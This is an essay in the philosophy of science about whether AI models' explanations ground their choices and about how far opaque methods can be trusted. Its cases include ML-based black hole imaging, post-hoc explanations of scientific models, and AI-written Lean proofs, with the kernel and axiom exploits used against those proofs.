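A fix that failed may still have been based on the model's diagnosis. A doctor can diagnose an infection correctly, prescribe an antibiotic because of that diagnosis, and then find that the bacteria are resistant. The gradient clipping case looks similar, because capping gradients is a standard response when they become too large. An action can also be based on a false explanation. If the model chose vectorisation because it expected fewer cache misses, it acted for a bad reason, as people often do.

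Models can therefore fail in many cases even if basing occurs in every one. Chacón Sartori's results suggest that a correct explanation does not reliably lead these models to a good action. That matters to anyone who might rely on them, but it does not show what produced a particular choice, which is what basing concerns. One could test for basing by keeping the measurements fixed, replacing the model's diagnosis and seeing whether the model chose a different change. Researchers have done this with chains of thought, but Chacón Sartori did not.

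A single case can count against the claim that a model based its choice on its reasoning if the two contradict each other. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a model chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model scores each option using its average payoff and how often it has been tried, and should pick the option with the highest score. The researchers compared the scores in the model's written reasoning with its choice. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, report that the reasoning was correct for 87 per cent of decisions, but that the models still took the greedy option, the best of those already tried, over the one they had just calculated to be best, so those choices did not rest on the calculation.

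This mismatch is known as the knowing-doing gap, and its size varies a lot. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment and reported a gap of between 3.1 and 9.1 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a practical remedy for tasks that a model can solve by writing a program. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, so the action follows from the stated procedure by design, as MYCIN's advice followed from the rules it printed.

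In Deb and Krishnan's own experiment, models often diagnosed a problem correctly but still got a bad result. Four models each managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. They had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and record a diagnosis each week. All four identified 84 to 88 per cent of the problems, usually within a week. The researchers scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 is the result of a simple ordering rule that ignores every symptom and 1 is the result of a program that applies Bayes's theorem to the same weekly reports. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23.

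Some of the worst decisions were overreactions to a correct diagnosis. DeepSeek recognised that a canal had closed, then ordered 80 units when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. The closure lasted two weeks, but the costs continued after it ended. In the nine runs where Claude did worse than the simple rule, about nine in ten of its emergency air orders coincided with a real disruption. These orders were probably based on the diagnoses, but they were far too expensive.

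Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether a model's internal estimate of its opponent's strategy affects its moves. Three models with public weights played simple repeated games against an opponent whose strategy they had to work out, and answered only with the letter of their chosen move. The researchers trained a simple readout to recover the model's estimate, then pushed its internal activity towards a different one. This moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Stating the estimate in the prompt had a much stronger effect on play but did not reliably improve the results.

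The models' moves therefore depended on their internal estimates, but only weakly. In about 95 per cent of games, the models would have earned more by playing the best reply to their own estimate. The moves' labels were a competing influence, since the models favoured the move called A even when their estimate favoured B. The label acted like the tarot cards in Lehrer's example, except that it was only one of several influences. The readout may also capture only part of what the model uses, in which case changing it would understate how much the moves depend on the estimates.

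### Gettier cases and luck

Chacón Sartori also compares the compiler results to Gettier cases, which are justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, like the one about the stopped clock. The philosopher Edmund Gettier wrote about such cases in 1963. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, discusses a case in which Mary's friend Nogot gives her good evidence that he owns a Ford, so she concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot does not own one, and she is right only because another friend, Havit, does.

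Harman argues that reasoning cannot give knowledge if it essentially involves a false conclusion, even an intermediate one. Mary reached her true belief through the false belief that Nogot owns a Ford. This fits his view of inference, in which she first infers an explanation of her evidence and then draws further conclusions from that explanation. If people went straight from their evidence to whatever it made highly probable, her reasoning would contain no false step to explain why she lacks knowledge.

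An engineer who reads the explanation about the cache could easily be in Mary's position. She finds it convincing, infers that vectorisation will reduce cache misses, and concludes that the program will run faster. It does, but she did not know that it would, because her reasoning included a false step. Another engineer might ignore the explanation and expect an improvement because the model's suggestions usually work. She reasons like the person in Harman's example who expects to get measles because a doctor says so and doctors are normally right about measles. Her reasoning includes no false step about the cache, although a success rate of 72 per cent would justify only moderate confidence.

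Whether the model was lucky also depends on what its choice was based on. Chacón Sartori attributes its successes to epistemic luck, meaning that it was right by accident rather than through competence. This is hard to reconcile with his own explanation of them. If the model chose well because its training text contains sound advice about compilers, its success was no accident, and only the reason it gave was wrong. Clancey's physicians often could not justify their good rules either, but they hesitated, whereas the model fluently gave a false reason. Comparing the model's choices with random changes could show how much of its success was due to competence. This comparison seems especially important when the gain is as small as 1.27 per cent.

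### Only the appearance of inference?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, doubt that a language model makes inferences to the best explanation at all. They argue that it produces likely continuations of a text, based on patterns in what people have written. People write many explanations, so the model's output looks like the result of weighing hypotheses.

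Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, and gives the battery as the most likely cause. A mechanic might give the same answer after comparing the two hypotheses. On their account, the model has not compared them, and it gives a most likely cause because such answers usually end with one. They add that a model proposes hypotheses but does not test them unless someone connects it to other systems. A model will often offer an explanation even when a person might say that she needs more information.

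The compiler results fit this account well. Cache misses are a familiar reason for slow programs, and the model cited them for a program whose miss rate hardly changed over ten rounds. The training results fit it less well, because the diagnoses usually matched the measurements of the particular run. They might have matched anyway if the same few problems come up in most training runs. One could check this by comparing each diagnosis with the measurements from a different run.

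Floridi and colleagues also infer too quickly what a model computes from how it produces text. A model could compare hypotheses to work out its probabilities for the next token, and assuming that it does not is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about. Floridi and colleagues suggest that a model does well on a reasoning test because it learnt the pattern from similar examples, and they take failure on an altered problem as a sign that it did not understand. People also do better on familiar problems, so this contrast alone cannot show that models do not reason.

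There is some direct evidence that the network has a limited ability to infer hidden causes from what it observes. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the readout usually recovered hidden facts about the opponent more accurately than the model stated them when asked. A similar readout applied to the raw record of the game did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the network must have inferred some of this information itself. In early rounds, its internal estimates changed roughly as Bayes's theorem requires, though this agreement had fallen by more than half by the tenth round.

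Inference to the best explanation does not have to be deliberate. Some philosophers think we believe what other people tell us because the best explanation of their saying it is that they have good reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we are not normally aware of reasoning in this way. A model's lack of explicit rules for weighing hypotheses therefore does not settle whether it makes such inferences, unless one accepts something like Boghossian's taking condition.

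Floridi and colleagues are right that output resembling a good inference is not enough to show that a model made one. Lipton sets himself a similar challenge in his account of scientists. He has to show that they judge an explanation likely because it is lovely, not merely that they tend to judge lovely explanations likely. One could test a language model by describing a car that will not start on a cold morning although its headlights are bright and its engine turns over at normal speed. Both facts count against a weak battery. If the model rejects that explanation and suggests a problem with the fuel supply, it has responded to how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. Floridi and colleagues could reply that people have written about headlights and batteries too, so a stricter test would use a machine invented for the purpose.

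## Scientific models: relying on a prediction without knowing its reasons

An engineer who ignores a language model's explanations about cache misses can still accept its suggestions if they usually make programs faster. Scientists who use neural networks are often in the same position, because many networks give a prediction without an explanation. Black hole imaging is a hard test of whether a prediction alone is enough, because nobody can check the picture by going to look at the black hole.

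### Filling the gaps in a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe together. As Doboszewski and Elder explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the group can resolve about as much detail as a telescope the size of the Earth. But each pair of telescopes supplies only one sample of the information needed for an image, and there are few pairs. Many very different images fit the same noisy data, so an imaging algorithm needs extra assumptions to select among them, for example that the image is smooth and compact.

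The Event Horizon Telescope's first image, published in 2019, shows a bright ring around M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. The team ran several conventional algorithms with many different settings and compared the results. They did the same for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Its ring appeared under most methods, but the bright spots on it moved depending on the method, so the astronomers trust the ring but not the spots.

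The team's official images do not use machine learning, but its data are piling up. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. The telescopes observe for about a week a year, and a planned extension would raise that to about three months. Doboszewski and Elder examine three faster or sharper methods:

- R2D2, which its developers built for a different group of radio telescopes, uses a series of neural networks. Each one corrects the image left by the one before: xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ(rᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁), where x is the image, N is a network and r is the part of the data that the image does not yet account for.
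- α-DPI uses a neural network to propose features of the source, such as the diameter of the ring, and then weights the proposals by how well they fit the telescope data.
- PRIMO learns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones, and fills the gaps accordingly. Its developers used it to make an image of M87* about twice as sharp from the 2017 data.

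Astronomers can look at every intermediate image R2D2 produces, but they cannot say why a network made a particular correction. PRIMO uses no neural network and is easier to follow, but Doboszewski and Elder worry more about PRIMO because of the simulations it learns from.

Those simulations model hot gas falling towards a black hole. When astronomers compared them with eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, no simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but longer runs showed that each failed at least one. The physics may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the computation may be too coarse, and nobody can yet tell which. If PRIMO filled gaps in an image of Sagittarius A*, it could carry any errors in the simulations into the image. This is less of a worry for M87*, because a clear class of simulations fits it.

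### What makes a process opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if, being human, she could not know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take this to mean that she cannot access and check every step. Nobody could check every step of a large simulation, even one without machine learning, though someone who understands a computer's circuits could do so for a program that prints "hello world".

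The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a neural network learns from opacity about what it learns. Doboszewski and Elder use this distinction to discuss networks that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. A network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and vice versa. The networks' makers knew the training procedure but could not easily find out which property of the galaxies each network had learnt to use, so they could not easily explain the failures.

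The simulations of Sagittarius A* are opaque in another way. Astronomers cannot trace a mismatch with the data back to any one assumption, even though people wrote the equations and chose the assumptions.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. She does not have to survey every step of the computation. If she did, nobody would be justified in believing the results of large simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's reliabilism to computers. They think it extends to other uses of computers, and Durán has since applied it to machine learning.

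In Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), reliability is a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and not merely a track record. A program that has been right ten times out of ten may have been lucky. Its record is evidence of the tendency, and Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks its results against measurements of the world.
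- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers compare models built in different ways. Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. Their agreement supports the timing better than the size.
- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques that went into the program.
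- **Expert knowledge** of the assumptions and of what results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, group the evidence for a program's reliability under three headings: technical performance, how well the program captures the relevant scientific concepts, and scrutiny by the communities concerned. They add that reliability comes in degrees.

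*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) offers a compatible account of machine learning, which also doesn't require users to see inside a model. It puts more emphasis than computational reliabilism does on how the properties that count in a system's favour make it reliable. This emphasis is worthwhile because an expert's approval is evidence that a model is reliable only if experts tend to approve of reliable models and reject unreliable ones. The same condition applies to every other item on the list.

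### Which cases does the success rate cover?

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that nobody can say how reliable a process is without first settling the range of cases over which to measure it. Suppose a program that matches faces to passports is right for 99 per cent of bare faces and 70 per cent of masked ones. If 2 per cent of travellers wear masks, it is right 98.4 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent do, as might happen in a pandemic, the figure falls to 81.6 per cent. An officer looking at a masked traveller should instead use the 70 per cent figure for masked faces. The success rate for masked travellers in poor light may be better still, but if one keeps narrowing the class, there will soon be too few cases to measure.

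Durán (2025) also discusses masks in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replying that the evidence for a program's reliability holds only under certain conditions. When those conditions change, users should suspend their trust in the program until the old conditions return or someone adapts it. We treat eyesight this way, trusting it to identify a barn on a clear day but not in fog.

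This advice is sensible for people who know which changes matter. A mask is easy to notice, but few people would expect a network to fail because its galaxies came from different simulation software. Opacity is a problem here even if reliabilists are right that a process can justify a belief without anyone understanding the process. People who know only a program's success rate have to wait for errors to discover that masks cause trouble, but they could predict this if they knew that the program measures the curve of the mouth.

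Humphreys raised a different objection, that a rare error can be serious enough to destroy our trust in a system while barely changing its success rate. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, which had worked well on Ariane 4, failed to store the rocket's horizontal velocity because the format was too small for the number.

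Durán offers several defences. If a program repeats a serious error when run again under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic; otherwise, it may have been bad luck. If better evidence shows that users trusted the program for the wrong reasons, they must revise their assessment. Only wider scrutiny will reveal some gaps. One American program flagged a woman as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A doctor who checked her history could have caught the mistake.

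The rocket is a less convincing counterexample than it looks, because the software's good record came from Ariane 4, which flew differently from Ariane 5. The problem was again the range of cases the record covered. When an error really is rare, how serious it is seems to affect what we should do more than what we should believe. If a face-matching program is wrong once in ten thousand cases, its next answer is very probably right, but a court may still refuse to convict anyone on that answer alone.

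Durán himself doesn't think accuracy is enough to make a method reliable. He discusses a network whose makers reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. He refuses to call it reliable because nothing in it reflects any theory of what leads people to crime. The best reason for a strict reliabilist to agree, even if the network's answers have been right, is that without a plausible connection between faces and crime, its accuracy probably comes from some accident of the photographs and will not last. So reasons to think a method could work are part of the evidence that it does.

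### Who vouches for the checks?

Every check relies on something else that could itself be checked. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, may depend on a random number generator, and a faulty generator would make the results faulty too. Goldman's reliabilism stops this regress, because a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want to explain why scientists bother with checks, so they require a researcher who relies on a check to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

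According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, people who have to answer for the consequences of relying on a system's results cannot simply assume those results are correct and must assess how trustworthy the system is. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that existing accounts of how scientists depend on one another do not fit opaque AI well. Those accounts describe networks of trust between people, and it is unclear who in such a network can vouch for a step that nobody can survey.

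For astronomy, Doboszewski and Elder give a practical answer in the form of four conditions:

1. The training data are large and varied enough to cover the physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. In a new domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

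They hold that an opaque method that meets the first three conditions can be trusted in familiar cases, such as repeated observations of M87* at the resolution astronomers already have. In unfamiliar cases, it must also meet the fourth. They see little need to make such methods explainable.

One of Doboszewski and Elder's examples is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers used these to train an image classifier, which then flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Astronomers inspected these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 per cent. Doboszewski and Elder present the classifier as a reliable opaque method, but judging by these figures, much of the reliability seems to have come from the astronomers. They could recognise an asteroid trail by sight, so they did not need to know how the classifier had found it.

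Black hole images offer no such endpoint, so independent evidence matters more. PRIMO's developers chose the masses of their simulated black holes partly from the 2019 analysis of M87*, and applied PRIMO to the same 2017 data. Agreement between PRIMO's image and the earlier one is therefore weaker support than it seems. No other method can yet confirm the extra detail in PRIMO's sharper image, and Doboszewski and Elder think nobody should rely on that detail. The developers also published a copy of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution. The evidence for the broad shape is better, because a version of PRIMO trained on random blobs instead of simulated black holes could also reconstruct black hole images.

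An astronomer who knows all this can be justified in believing that M87* has a bright ring, even if she cannot follow the algorithm.

### Why a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough

Scientists usually also want to know why things are as they are. It is tempting to train a reliable model, apply an explanation method such as SHAP and read the answer off the result. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not work, however good the model and the explanation are. They write the procedure as a chain:

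f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from conditions to outcomes. The trained model h* approximates f. An explanation method E takes h* and produces an explanation g* = E(h*), which approximates h*. A reliability test compares the outputs of h* with the outcomes of f, and a faithfulness test compares g* with h*. A claim about mechanism depends on comparing how h* works with how f works, which neither test does.

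In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learnt that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors gave them more intensive care. The predictions were right for patients who received that care, and a faithful explanation would report that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But anyone who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be wrong. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the care that had made the predictions correct.

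Oh and Jin base their own argument on three cases. In the first, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images held back from the same sources as the training images. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. These explanations were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals that correlation disappeared, and the networks lost about half their performance.

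In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease everywhere researchers can test. The patient's position during the X-ray may be such a feature. Suppose one model detects the disease and another detects the position. If sick and healthy patients always lie differently, the two models give the same answers, and testing more such patients will not show which model detects the disease. Researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could alter an image to show this, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, but either step requires already knowing which parts of the image belong to the disease.

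A faithful explanation is more useful here than Oh and Jin's conclusion might suggest. It would identify the feature the model used, and so show which of the two models the researchers had. If the feature was position, a radiologist would recognize from medical knowledge that it is not a symptom.

In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every input and uses no misleading feature. Suppose a shop worker stacks cans in a triangle, laying one can in the top row, two in the next and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + n cans in n rows. A model could find the total by adding up the rows or by computing n(n + 1)/2, and both methods are right for every n. A faithful explanation of the second model would describe how it multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, but not how the stack is built.

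Perfect reliability and faithfulness are thus compatible with a false account of the mechanism. Oh and Jin conclude that these properties cannot justify a true account either. A scientist who happened to have the model that adds up the rows would believe something true about the stack, but if reliability and faithfulness were her only grounds, she would be right by luck, like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment.

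Allowing only models whose parts match the known causes does not fully avoid the problem. Oh and Jin argue that the scientist has then put the structure in herself, as an assumption about the world. The model can still work differently from the phenomenon below the level of detail she has specified.

Another reply uses inference to the best explanation. If a model keeps predicting correctly in unfamiliar conditions, perhaps the best explanation is that it captures the real mechanism. This can be a good argument, but it depends on the premise that models with the wrong mechanism rarely predict so well. Evidence for that premise has to come from other cases in which the mechanism is known, so Oh and Jin can accept the argument without giving up their conclusion.

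They claim too much when they include counterfactual relations in the "structure" that the chain cannot reveal. The formula n(n + 1)/2 correctly gives the number of cans one would need after adding a row, even though it does not describe how people stack cans. A model that matched what would happen under every possible change would give correct answers to counterfactual questions, whatever its inner workings. The pneumonia model does not, because its data record only who died under the usual care, not who would have died under different care.

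### Models as a source of hypotheses

Oh and Jin distinguish two conclusions a scientist might draw from the chain. The chain cannot by itself justify a how-actually claim, which is a claim about how the phenomenon really works. It can contribute to a how-possibly claim, which proposes a mechanism that might be right, provided the scientist can relate that mechanism to existing theory, to systems that people already understand or to a test.

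They take the distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who is more optimistic about learning from opaque models. In her view, understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by opacity. Link uncertainty is high for the network that judged criminals by their faces but low for the asteroid classifier, because astronomers already know why an asteroid leaves a streak in a long exposure. More evidence for the link can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one, even if much of how the model works remains unknown.

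Sullivan therefore agrees with Oh and Jin that the decisive evidence comes from outside the model. But opacity matters somewhat more than Sullivan's view suggests, because researchers must know which feature the model uses before they can look for evidence that it matters in the world. Post-hoc explanations can help them identify that feature.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had earlier defended post-hoc explanations on these grounds. Like Fleisher, Oh answered Rudin by comparing them to the approximations scientists use, but he added that researchers must state the limits of these explanations and test the hypotheses drawn from them.

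His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of human pancreas tissue. Most accounts of the disease concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin. Explanations of the best model showed that it relied instead on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The analysis also pointed to fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells, and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

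The measurements justify the belief about the distance, and would do so even if the explanation that prompted them had been unfaithful, because the origin of a hypothesis does not affect whether a test supports it. The finding about beta cells challenges the usual view of the disease less than Oh suggests, because a symptom can predict a disease better than its cause does. The distance does not establish the mechanism either. Fat cells may release substances that harm the islets, as Klein and colleagues suspect from their results, or diabetes may itself change where fat builds up in the pancreas. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change either the distribution of fat or the disease and see what happens to the other.

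## Computer-checked proofs: justification that does not depend on how the proof was found

Researchers can test a hypothesis about the pancreas only by studying more pancreases. A mathematical proof is easier to test because everything needed to check it is on the page. Checking a long proof can still take experts years, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a sufficiently exact language. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs in such languages that run to millions of lines, and no person has read them in full.

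### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A statement in Lean is a type, which is roughly a specification, and a proof is an expression that has that type. A small program called the kernel works out the type of the expression and accepts the proof if it matches the statement. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
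    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, ∃ means "there is", and `hm` and `hn` are the assumptions that m and n are even. The last two lines are the proof, which goes like this:

1. Since m and n are even, take numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b.
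2. Offer a + b as the number c that the statement requires.
3. Replace m with 2a and n with 2b, which leaves 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) to prove.
4. Apply the distributive law, which Lean's library calls `Nat.mul_add`.

The distributive law is also a theorem with a proof. Lean defines addition by x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, and doubling follows the rules 2·0 = 0 and 2(y + 1) = 2y + 2. The law holds for b = 0, because 2(a + 0) = 2a = 2a + 2·0. If it holds for b, then it holds for b + 1:

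2(a + (b + 1)) = 2((a + b) + 1) = 2(a + b) + 2 = (2a + 2b) + 2 = 2a + (2b + 2) = 2a + 2(b + 1)

The third equality uses the assumption about b, and the others only unfold definitions. Longer proofs reduce to the same few kinds of step.

If the proof had used a·b in step 2, the kernel would have rejected it, because the equation 2a + 2b = 2ab is not always true. It holds when a and b are both 2 but fails when they are both 1.

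The command `rw` runs a small program that writes part of the proof. That program could have bugs, and so could a language model that writes the whole proof, but those bugs don't matter as long as the kernel works, because the kernel examines only the finished expression. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, stresses in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's soundness must never depend on the software that builds proofs.

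### The kernel, the axioms and the statement

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. As de Moura explains, the disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, where some parameters dropped out before the kernel had checked them. Someone could hide a malformed expression in those parameters and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

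A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted Kumar's disproof, because the version used was a week old and contained an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares independent checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that also fails to start. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But de Moura reports that a search with an AI system then found further bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bugs. A third, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design, so its agreement added little evidence.

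*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The consistency proof relies on the official kernel and on the assumption that a standard form of set theory is consistent. The chain of checks still ends in something unproved, as it did for Durán and Formanek's simulations, but most of mathematics relies on a similar assumption.

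One can also cheat by adding an axiom to a proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists the ones a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why one should read the list. The security firm found a text operation that gave an empty string under Lean's logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, and the list of axioms exposed the problem because it included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler.

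Finally, the formal statement has to match what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean as a claim about all a, b and c in `Nat`, the claim is false, because `Nat` includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

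In this case people would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code stated its main theorem.

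### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 ran to 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of Lean. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

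Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the checks on a proof for which people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities. The team recompiled everything from source and confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. One outside tool confirmed that the statement was the intended one, and another, nanoda, accepted the whole proof. Many of the intermediate theorems are restricted versions of famous results, with definitions that suit only this argument. That cannot weaken the conclusion, because the same build derives the theorem as stated in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, which is checked by human experts.

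The project's theorem was not new, and mathematicians already had good reason to believe it. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

Checking the next large case did reveal something about the published record. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as molecules do into atoms. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people.

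Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were slips such as misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

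A group theorist who had worked through the flawed argument and accepted it believed a true theorem, perhaps with justification, but her reasoning relied on a false step. Harman's Mary was in a similar position when she correctly believed that one of her friends owned a Ford but had the wrong friend in mind.

The statement is harder to be sure of here than in Fermat's case. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the statement draws on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

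That evidence can rule out one kind of mistake. If a faulty definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. But if a faulty definition were too broad, the claim would be weaker than intended and easier to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, so only someone who reads the definitions can rule out this mistake.

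### VP ≠ VNP

*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, records that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that had been open for more than four decades. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Bill Gasarch, explains Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

The conjecture concerns two ways of getting a number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid with entries aᵢⱼ, both add up a product for every way σ of picking one entry from each row and column:

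DET = Σ ± a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

PERM = Σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

There are n! such products, which is more than three million for n = 10. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs at most about nᵏ additions and multiplications, for some fixed k. VP is the class of polynomials with short calculations of this kind, and VNP consists of sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant showed that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so the two classes differ if and only if the permanent has no short calculation.

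Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant c. Since nᵏ is 2 to the power k·log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, no polynomial number of operations is enough. The proof uses a rank argument for one case and diagonalisation, which rules out every possible short calculation in turn, for the other. Researchers in a well-known programme had hoped to settle the question with algebraic geometry, but this proof uses almost none.

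The result does not settle the more famous P = NP question, on which Valiant modelled this one. Fortnow points out that calculations limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs.

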